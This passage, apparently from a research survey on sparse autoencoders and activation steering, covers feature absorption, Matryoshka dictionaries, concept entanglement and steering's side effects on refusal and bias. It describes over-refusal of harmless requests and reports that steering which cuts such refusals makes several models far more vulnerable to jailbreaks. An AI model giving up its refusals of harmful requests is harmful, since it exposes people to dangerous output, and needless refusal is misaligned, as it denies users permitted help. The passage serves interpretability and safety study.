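A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if too few features are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) test this in *Sparse but Wrong* by varying L0, the average number of active features per token. In one artificial dataset, two of five concepts were present on average, and one concept was correlated with the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the four concepts each included part of the fifth, even though training started from the correct solution.

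Mixing concepts again lowers the loss. In a larger dataset with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 when restricted to an L0 of 5. The trained dictionary, which mixed concepts in every feature, had an error of 2.73 under the same restriction. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct. Researchers who choose a dictionary because it reconstructs well with few active features may therefore be choosing the one that mixes concepts more.

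Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features worked best as classifiers at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the average overlap between decoder directions rose sharply, as it did in the artificial data when L0 was too low. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and the Qwen-Scope dictionaries keep 50 or 100 features per token. The best value may differ between models and layers, so these dictionaries may not be too sparse, but the results are a reason to check before steering with them.

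Allowing more active features should also reduce absorption, since Karvonen and colleagues found less of it at higher L0, but sparser dictionaries often have features that are easier for people to understand.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main attempt to fix absorption changes what the dictionary must reconstruct. In *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, the first few thousand features form a small dictionary inside a larger one, which lies inside a larger one still. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all the levels at once by adding up their errors:

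$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. (The full loss has a further term that keeps features from going dead.)

Suppose the D feature belongs to the smallest level and the dog feature only to a larger one. The smallest level then has to reconstruct "dog" without the dog feature. If the D feature activates, the squared error there is 1, because only $\mathbf{k}$ is missing. If it doesn't, the error is 2, so training now favors keeping the D feature active on "dog". Once it is active, the dog feature should contribute only $\mathbf{k}$, since adding $\mathbf{p}$ a second time would increase the error at the larger level.

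Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka dictionary with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK in which the number of active features can vary from token to token. Both had 65,536 features, with an average of 40 active per token. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

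In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had an intact feature for female words. In a dictionary of 1,000, that feature no longer activated on the name "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a specific feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that still activated on the name.

The extra errors make training about 50% slower, and the reconstructions explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%. The benefits are also less consistent outside the usual settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design was often no better than other designs when more than 200 features were active. In the smaller model Pythia-160M, it lost its advantage on a test of whether zeroing features can remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier.

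A more basic problem is that the inner levels are small dictionaries, so they hedge. The smallest level in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 features, well within the range where hedging was severe. The work on hedging proposes giving the inner levels less weight in the loss as a compromise. Hedging adds a positive amount of each child feature to the parent's encoder vector, and absorption adds a negative amount. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, these two distortions almost cancelled when the inner level had a weight of 0.25.

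For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These weights scored better than both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary dictionary on several tests, including one that measures whether zeroing a class's features damages the classifiers for other classes. But higher weights on the inner levels did better on the test for unwanted correlations, even though the two tests are supposed to measure the same thing. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, and they don't expect a single set of weights to suit every concept.

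*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to training objectives that enforce sparsity one example at a time. It adds a term that encourages consistency across examples, and reports less of both without worse reconstruction.

### Soft absorption

A parent feature can be active wherever it should be but at the wrong strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises.

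The toy case can produce this too. Suppose "dog" can be present at different strengths $t$, so that the token's vector is $\mathbf{p}+t\mathbf{k}$, and the D feature's encoder vector is $\mathbf{p}-0.3\,\mathbf{k}$. The feature's activation is then $1-0.3t$, which is 0.7 when $t$ is 1 and 0.1 when $t$ is 3. The dog feature supplies the rest of $\mathbf{p}$. Zeroing the D feature would remove 70% of the letter's direction when $t$ is 1 but only 10% when $t$ is 3. The feature is active in both cases, so checking only whether it is on or off would not reveal a problem in either.

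Grandien and colleagues studied dictionaries for image representations from the models CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. They linked features into hierarchies by how often one is active when another is. For each parent, they computed the rank correlation between its activation and that of its most active child, using only inputs on which at least one child was active. They also measured how often the parent's activation was at least as high as that child's.

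Ordinary TopK dictionaries scored low on both measures. Two kinds of Matryoshka dictionary, one with nested sizes and one with nested sparsity levels, generally did better but were still susceptible to soft absorption. A design with a built-in hierarchy reliably made parents and children activate together, but their activation strengths were still poorly correlated. Its hierarchy also had little meaning, since the children were often no more specific than their parents. The pattern was similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem to how researchers train the dictionaries.

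A low correlation is weaker evidence than a gap in activation, because it could mean either that a strong child suppresses its parent or that the two strengths are unrelated, as they sometimes should be. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken. The experiments also cover only images, so it is unclear how common soft absorption is in dictionaries for text.

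### Evidence from steering and other edits

None of the studies of absorption, hedging or sparsity described above reports a direct test of the harm to steering. Such a test would amplify or suppress the same concept once with an absorbed feature and once with an intact one, then compare the side effects on the model's output. The "short" experiment comes closest because it measured the loss of one concept after the removal of another and traced the loss to the absorbed direction, but it zeroed only one feature on one word.

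Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B gave for a word. They zeroed the feature for the true letter and set the feature for a new letter to its usual activation. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but it was completely effective on some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. Absorption would explain both results, because zeroing a feature cannot affect a word that doesn't activate it, and larger dictionaries have more such words. But the researchers did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

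The most relevant evidence on Matryoshka dictionaries is Karvonen and colleagues' use of RAVEL. They replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make Gemma-2-2B place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The Matryoshka design scored best, but the score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of other facts, so it does not show that the design had fewer side effects. Most of the other evidence that Matryoshka dictionaries isolate concepts better comes from classifiers applied to the edited activations, not from text the model wrote.

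Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the mixed features caused by hedging and a low L0 help explain disappointing results from steering, but they did not test this by steering with any of their dictionaries. They reason that amplifying a mixed feature may push the model towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

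Studies that measure side effects rarely examine whether the dictionary caused them. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that steering a model that writes radiology reports usually caused more off-target changes than intended ones. Absorption may have contributed, but the counting method did too, because when the original report was vague, such as "No significant interval change", any more detailed report counted as a large off-target change.

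## When the model itself ties concepts together

Absorption and hedging are faults in a dictionary, so a better dictionary could in principle avoid them. But no dictionary can prevent off-target effects if later layers of the model use the same mechanism for two concepts. Amplifying or suppressing a feature only moves the activation vector along some direction, and every direction that changes one concept would then also change the other.

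### Entanglement in the dictionary or in the model

Suppose a small push $\mathbf{v}$ at some layer changes a model's gender bias by $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ and its age bias by $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have length 1 and a cosine of $c$. If the two directions differ, a push along

$$\mathbf{a}-c\,\mathbf{b}$$

changes gender bias and leaves age bias alone. Scaled to length 1, this push changes gender bias by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, compared with 1 for a push along $\mathbf{a}$ itself. When $c$ is 0.6, the figure is 0.8, so avoiding the side effect costs little. When $c$ is 0.99, it is 0.14, and the push must be seven times as long to have the same effect on gender bias. A push that long may weaken everything else in the vector when the model rescales it. When $c$ is 1, no push separates the two.

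The model itself ties two concepts together if no reasonably small change to its activations shifts one without the other. If such a change exists but the feature's decoder direction differs from it, the entanglement comes from the dictionary.

Whether editing one concept also changes another can depend on the layer. If a model works out a city's language from its country, an early edit to the country will change the language too, even if the two have perpendicular directions at that layer. Once the model has computed the language, a later edit might change only the country.

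A feature that mixes two concepts may be accurate. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the network correctly.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, also raised age bias. The researchers chose 29 features by their labels from a dictionary of about 34 million. Most concerned social bias, political ideology or neutrality, but others concerned refusal, agreement and Asian food.

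They steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the model five sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, tested its general abilities. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and the other two sets contained opinion questions on abortion and immigration.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features. They looked for changes in bias and political answers only within this range, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the results.

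The rises of 10% in gender bias and 13% in age bias came from amplifying the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5. The label doesn't indicate whether amplifying the feature increases or reduces bias. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with "he" and with "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead.

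The political results show a similar pattern. Amplifying an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature does not appear to activate on text about immigration. The feature chosen for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the immigration feature responds to a single argument, that foreigners take jobs from native workers, and may be a poor feature to steer with. The 21.6 points matter more than the contrast, because they are more than two fifths of the feature's effect on its own topic.

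A feature for left-wing politics lowered anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. Both changes are on target for such a broad feature. Together with the anti-abortion result, they suggest the model may place the two issues on a common left–right scale.

Amplifying either of two other features, "multiple perspectives and balance" or "neutrality and impartiality", tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age-bias score by 17%, the disability-bias score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly. The model may have a general tendency to rely on stereotypes, which would explain why amplifying one feature can lower all nine scores and why a gender-bias feature affects age bias.

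The measurements are noisy because the researchers estimated the probability of each answer from only ten samples. For a single question with a true probability of 50%, the standard error is about 16 points. Averaging over many questions reduces this, but the scores still fluctuated visibly near a steering strength of zero. A change of 3.9 points could be partly noise, but a change of 21.6 points probably isn't. The researchers also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, and steering during reading may have added side effects.

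### The same tie without a dictionary

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic also tried to change the model's answers by prompting, which doesn't involve a dictionary. They wrote five prompts for each topic, telling the model to hold views ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and then asked it the questions on both topics.

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers (%) | Anti-immigration answers (%) |
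|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1 | 40.9 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.5 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1 | 48.5 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.7 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.9 | 51.9 |
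| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Changing the prompt from "generally for" to "generally against" abortion rights raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35. The side effect was half the size of the intended one, close to the ratio for the anti-abortion feature (21.6 to 50). Immigration prompts affected answers about abortion in much the same way. This is good evidence that the link between the two topics lies in the model, since it appears with both prompting and feature steering.

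It is uncertain how strongly the model ties the two concepts together, though. Anti-immigration answers rose by only 8 points between the two "strongly" worded abortion prompts, mainly because the prompt in favour of abortion rights produced such answers an unexpectedly high 40.9% of the time.

The tie may also be a default that the model can override. People who oppose abortion are perhaps more likely to oppose immigration, at least in the model's training text, so the model could reasonably predict one view from the other. None of the ten prompts described a person who opposes abortion and welcomes immigration. If the model could answer consistently as such a person, some internal state must separate the two views, and a suitable edit might reproduce that state.

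Anthropic ran this comparison only for abortion and immigration. The rise in age bias could still come from either the dictionary or the model.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

Facts about cities allow a more exact test than political opinions do. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues used to compare Matryoshka dictionaries with other designs. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

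To change the continent the model assigns to Paris, for example, researchers replace the part of the Paris activation vector that supposedly represents the continent with the same part of the Tokyo vector. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Asia but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value, and the *isolation* score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The final score is the average:

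$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12\,(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso})$$

On questions the model already answers correctly, an edit that does nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of 100%, so its combined score is about 50%. A combined score near 50% is therefore poor, although it may look like a partial success.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the right part of the vector in Llama2-7B. One method used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and a linear classifier to select the ones relevant to each attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training directly on the effects of the swap. Multi-task DAS also trains them to leave the other attributes unchanged.

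| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The autoencoder did slightly worse than making no edit. This may be partly because its features were chosen to detect an attribute rather than to change it. The method also replaced the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which loses some information.

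With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS largely removed this side effect, so the effect came from the choice of directions, not from the model.

But even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. Language and continent could be separated, though. Correlation alone doesn't explain this pattern, because Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as among the least correlated attributes. The two have the same set of possible answers, which may lead the model to process them in similar ways.

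Some of these side effects are sensible. If Paris were in Japan, its residents would probably speak Japanese, so it is reasonable for a model's answer about the language to change when its representation of the city's country is edited, but RAVEL counts that change as a failure.

The ties also weakened in later layers. For the country attribute, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who edited only layer 8 might therefore conclude that the concepts are entangled, even though an edit at layer 16 would mostly avoid the off-target effects. Huang and colleagues edited only the vector at the last token of each name, so they could also have missed separate representations elsewhere.

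### Later results for autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues used a method more favorable to autoencoders when they ran RAVEL on their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They trained a mask to choose features by their effects, rewarding both the intended change and the preservation of other attributes. They tested only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes for each.

For comparison, they combined multi-task DAS with a trained mask and scored 0.87. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% and 66% for Llama2-7B because it comes from a different model and a smaller set of attributes. But it shows that Gemma-2-2B has directions that separate these attributes fairly well, so interference well beyond this level probably comes from the dictionary.

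The results also varied with the dictionary, even though the model stayed the same. Besides the advantage of the Matryoshka design, scores were higher when more than 400 features were active per token, far above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with few active features has to pack several concepts into each one.

However, high scores on RAVEL do not prove that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries that scored close to fully trained ones on several benchmarks, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting points. They also note that RAVEL scores saturate at some sites in a model. Perhaps a trained mask can assemble a useful edit from almost any large set of directions.

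Other benchmarks give conflicting results on how much autoencoders help. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for finding the part of a hidden vector that represents a given variable in a task. DAS performed best, and autoencoder features were no better than the model's individual neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders allowed more precise control of concepts than the original model's units when activations were only partially suppressed. The paper also introduced a method that sets the amount of suppression based on the distribution of a feature's activations when the concept is present. Of the methods compared, it caused the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. But perplexity mainly reflects general damage, so a small increase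 could hide a large effect on one related concept.

The supervised methods have a limitation too. DAS searches only for flat subspaces of the activation vector, so its failure to separate two attributes shows only that no flat subspace separates them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on the same kind of task from methods that use non-linear functions. A non-linear edit might therefore separate country and language even if ordinary steering, which adds a direction, cannot.

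### Brain recordings: steerable, entangled or not encoded

In their survey, Shi and colleagues single out a medical study as an explicit test of whether steering preserves other concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) examined SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, three models of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. All three had been trained further to tell normal from abnormal recordings. The data came from 3,036 people, and the concepts were abnormality, age, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication.

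For each concept, the researchers fit a direction in the model's activations and rank the dictionary's features by how closely their decoder directions align with it. They then clamp a growing fraction $f$ of the features, starting with the best aligned, to their average values in a target group. To make an abnormal recording look normal, for example, they use the averages for normal recordings.

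After each step, one linear probe measures how well the edited vectors still reveal the target concept, and another does the same for a single off-target concept. The off-target concept is abnormality, or age when abnormality is the target. Each probe receives an AUROC score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The selectivity of the edit is the area between the two curves:

$$\Delta=\int_0^1\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{off-target}}(f)-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df$$

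Suppose both probes start at 0.9. The target probe drops to 0.5 once a tenth of the features are clamped, and the off-target probe only once nine tenths are. Both must end at chance, because at $f=1$ every recording has identical features. The area is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. To correct for one probe being more fragile than the other, the researchers subtract the average area for features clamped in random order. The difference is the *excess selectivity*.

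They sort the results into three groups:

- **Encoded and steerable.** The probe detects the concept well at the start, and excess selectivity is high. Examples are age and abnormality in the last two layers of SleepFM, and anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM.
- **Encoded but entangled.** The probe detects the concept well, but excess selectivity is near zero. Abnormality in REVE belongs here, as do age in layer 4 of LaBraM and psychiatric medication in layer 1 of SleepFM. In the last two cases, clamping destroyed the target and off-target information together, which the paper compares to a wrecking ball.
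- **Weakly encoded.** The target probe starts below 0.7, so there is little to remove. Sex was in this group for all three models.

Information missing from the dictionary could not explain the second group, because replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's AUROC for abnormality by at most 0.017. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also warn that a feature that looks pure because it activates for only one concept can still cause a collapse when clamped.

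They attribute the entangled cases to the structure of the models' representations, but their test can't rule out the dictionary as the cause. They compared seven dictionary sizes by how the features activated, then fixed the size for the steering tests. A different dictionary might have separated age from abnormality in LaBraM. The probes are another possible source of error. If abnormal recordings are more common in some age groups, an age probe may learn to rely partly on signs of illness. Its score would then fall when those signs disappear, even if the model represents age separately.

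The edits also changed far more than one feature. In one SleepFM example, the spectrum of an abnormal recording matched the healthy range only after the researchers clamped 164 of 1,024 features.

### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the dictionary, steering the concept by another method, and reversing the sign of the steering each give some information about what causes a side effect. The table also lists general damage from strong steering as a possible cause.

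| Test | Fault in the dictionary | Tie in the model | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different dictionary | Side effect changes | Side effect stays | Stays if the push is equally long |
| Use another method | Side effect may disappear | Side effect stays | Depends on how strong the method is |
| Reverse the sign | Side effect reverses | Side effect reverses | Side effect keeps its direction |

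**Reversing the sign** therefore helps to identify general damage but can't distinguish a bad feature from a tie in the model. If $\Delta(\alpha)$ is the change in a score at strength $\alpha$, the part that reverses is

$$\frac{\Delta(\alpha)-\Delta(-\alpha)}{2}$$

and the part that doesn't is half the sum of the two changes. For example, if a push of 5 raises a score by 8 points and a push of −5 lowers it by 4, the reversing part is 6 and the other part is 2. Anthropic tested both signs, and its figure of 21.6 points is the difference between the two ends of the range, or twice the reversing part. Damage that is equal at both ends cancels out of this figure, although damage that is worse at one end would not.

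**Using another method** has produced the best evidence so far that the model itself ties concepts together. This evidence comes from the prompts about abortion and immigration and from the agreement among RAVEL's supervised methods. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods are too similar. For example, a direction computed from examples of biased text could mix gender and age bias for the same reason a feature does, which is that the two occur together in the text.

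Changing the dictionary is the most direct test of whether it causes a side effect. Karvonen and colleagues did this for RAVEL, but Anthropic did not vary the size of its dictionary. A side effect that persists across several dictionaries could still come from a flaw they share, because dictionaries trained with the same objective tend to show similar feature hedging and absorption.

A stronger test would follow multi-task DAS and train a direction to change gender bias without changing age bias. If that direction worked at a strength that didn't degrade the model's output, the original side effect would have come from the feature. The more likely explanation would be that the model itself ties the two biases together if repeated attempts failed at several layers. None of these studies ran this test to follow up the Claude 3 Sonnet results.

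## Effects on refusal, honesty and other safety behaviour

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, get its facts right and avoid flattering its users. Steering one of these behaviours often changes others, so developers can't always adjust each one separately, as they would like.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In an early test, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the model's residual stream after its sixth layer. To find features that cause refusal, they examined a single reply in which the model declined a dangerous request. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two of the reply's tokens. They clamped the activations of candidates from this group to 12 and kept the feature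 that raised refusals most consistently.

The table gives results for that feature at two clamp values and for a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling the model to consider safety. WildGuard includes many deceptively worded requests. The harmless half of XSTest contains alarming words used innocently, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

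| Result (%) | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
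| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Steering also made the model harder to manipulate over several turns of conversation. The average success rate of such attacks fell from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher clamp.

On WildGuard, clamping the feature seems to make the model more likely to refuse without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without steering, the model refused harmful requests 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 50 points with the feature clamped at 10 and 28 points at 12.

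Refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far too often. They also amplified a philosophy feature, which has no obvious link to safety, and this could reduce accuracy even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. These results suggest general damage from a strong clamp on every token, rather than a specific link between refusal and arithmetic. The dictionary's reconstruction error isn't the cause, since they added it back.

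A shorter experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had similar results. The model refused 80% of harmful WildGuard requests, up from 60%, and 12% of harmless ones, up from 3%. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

### Nine areas of safety at once

O'Brien and colleagues measured refusal and general ability, but few of the behaviours in between. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, cover nine areas with 18 datasets:

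- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias, such as stereotyped answers to BBQ questions
- explicit bias, meaning agreement with toxic statements about a group
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts or goes beyond a supplied text
- extrinsic hallucination, which invents facts when there is no such text
- social behaviours, such as flattery, posing as a human and favouring certain brands
- reasoning
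- epistemic integrity, which includes rejecting misconceptions and not distorting a user's opinion when rephrasing it
- normative judgement, which covers everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions

One study steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then tested the models in all nine areas it covered. It compared five steering methods, none of which uses dictionary features. Each method computes a direction from contrasting prompts. Two of them remove that direction from the model's activations, and the other three add a multiple of it.

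Let $y_d$ be the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. If $T$ is the set of datasets for the target area and $O$ the set for all other areas, then

$$\text{Effectiveness}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}$$

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures the typical size of the side effects, giving extra weight to large ones. If four other datasets each change by 5 points, entanglement is 5 points. If one changes by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 10 points, although the average change is still 5.

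The next table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combined over models and methods.

| Area affected | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to be less biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
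| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning hardly changed in Siu and colleagues' experiments, whereas Phi-3 Mini's benchmark scores collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Even with it, social behaviours and moral judgement changed substantially, so intact benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model's other safety behaviours are unchanged.

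Individual results were much larger than these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and removing refusal lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. Steering against intrinsic hallucination also made Llama more explicitly biased and partly compliant with harmful requests. These effects on Llama occurred even when Siu and colleagues steered only on prompts whose activations passed a similarity test, which usually reduced side effects.

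The entanglement formula squares each change, so it counts improvements as well as harm. An appendix separates the two, leaving out political opinions. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total. They outnumbered beneficial changes by only 515 to 343, with 132 cases of no change, so their share is high mainly because they were larger. The one exception in the breakdown by area was that removing refusal mostly improved epistemic integrity.

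Some of the smaller entries in the table could be noise. Random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling when they are squared, and each social-behaviour test has only about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves a score by about 0.9 points. The language model that judged those answers also agreed only moderately well with human judges.

The formulas and tests would work equally well for dictionary features, but the sizes of the side effects may not carry over, because they varied with the method even when the target and model stayed the same. One method for reducing extrinsic hallucination in Llama also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while another made it worse. If the model had a fixed link between the two kinds of hallucination, both methods would have had the same side effect. A dictionary feature for the same behaviour would have yet another direction, so its side effects could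 differ again.

Siu and colleagues only steered models to refuse less, because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything. Phi-3 Mini showed a milder version of that problem, refusing many harmless requests.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Few developers would want to remove refusal altogether, but many would like their models to stop rejecting harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering can do this safely. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

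- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

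The study compared five ways of computing a direction in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, every method also had to preserve refusals of harmful requests, usually by learning from examples of such refusals. The table gives each model's score without steering, followed by the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores mean safer responses.

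| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

On plain harmful requests, most changes in safety were small and not statistically significant. With jailbreaks, safety fell for every steering method in every model. In the worst case, it fell from 55 to 25, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a 55% drop. Steering left general abilities mostly intact, so a developer who tested only general abilities and plain harmful requests would probably have approved it.

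How the steering was tuned may explain part of the contrast. Its strength and position were chosen to best separate harmless from plainly harmful requests on a validation set that contained no jailbreaks, so good results on these plain requests are partly a product of that selection.

Goyal and Daumé explain the loss of safety using a two-dimensional projection of the model's activations, in which harmful requests with jailbreaks lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. Steering the model to comply with borderline harmless requests can therefore also make it comply with harmful requests that use jailbreaks. One of the five methods makes its steering direction perpendicular to a direction for justified refusal. This method often reduced safety less than the others, but safety still fell by 25 points in the larger Llama model.

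They left dictionary features out of the comparison, citing poor steering results and evidence that autoencoders often fail to find a clean feature for refusal. The explanation would also apply to a feature if suppressing it made the model more willing to comply in general. O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a refusal feature made attacks in manipulative conversations less successful, which is consistent with this.

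### Removing the safety cost of a steering vector

Even steering that has nothing to do with refusal can weaken a model's defences. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, computed vectors from contrasting prompts for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They then tried to remove the part of each vector $\mathbf{v}$ that causes the damage:

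$$\mathbf{v}^*=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{r}$$

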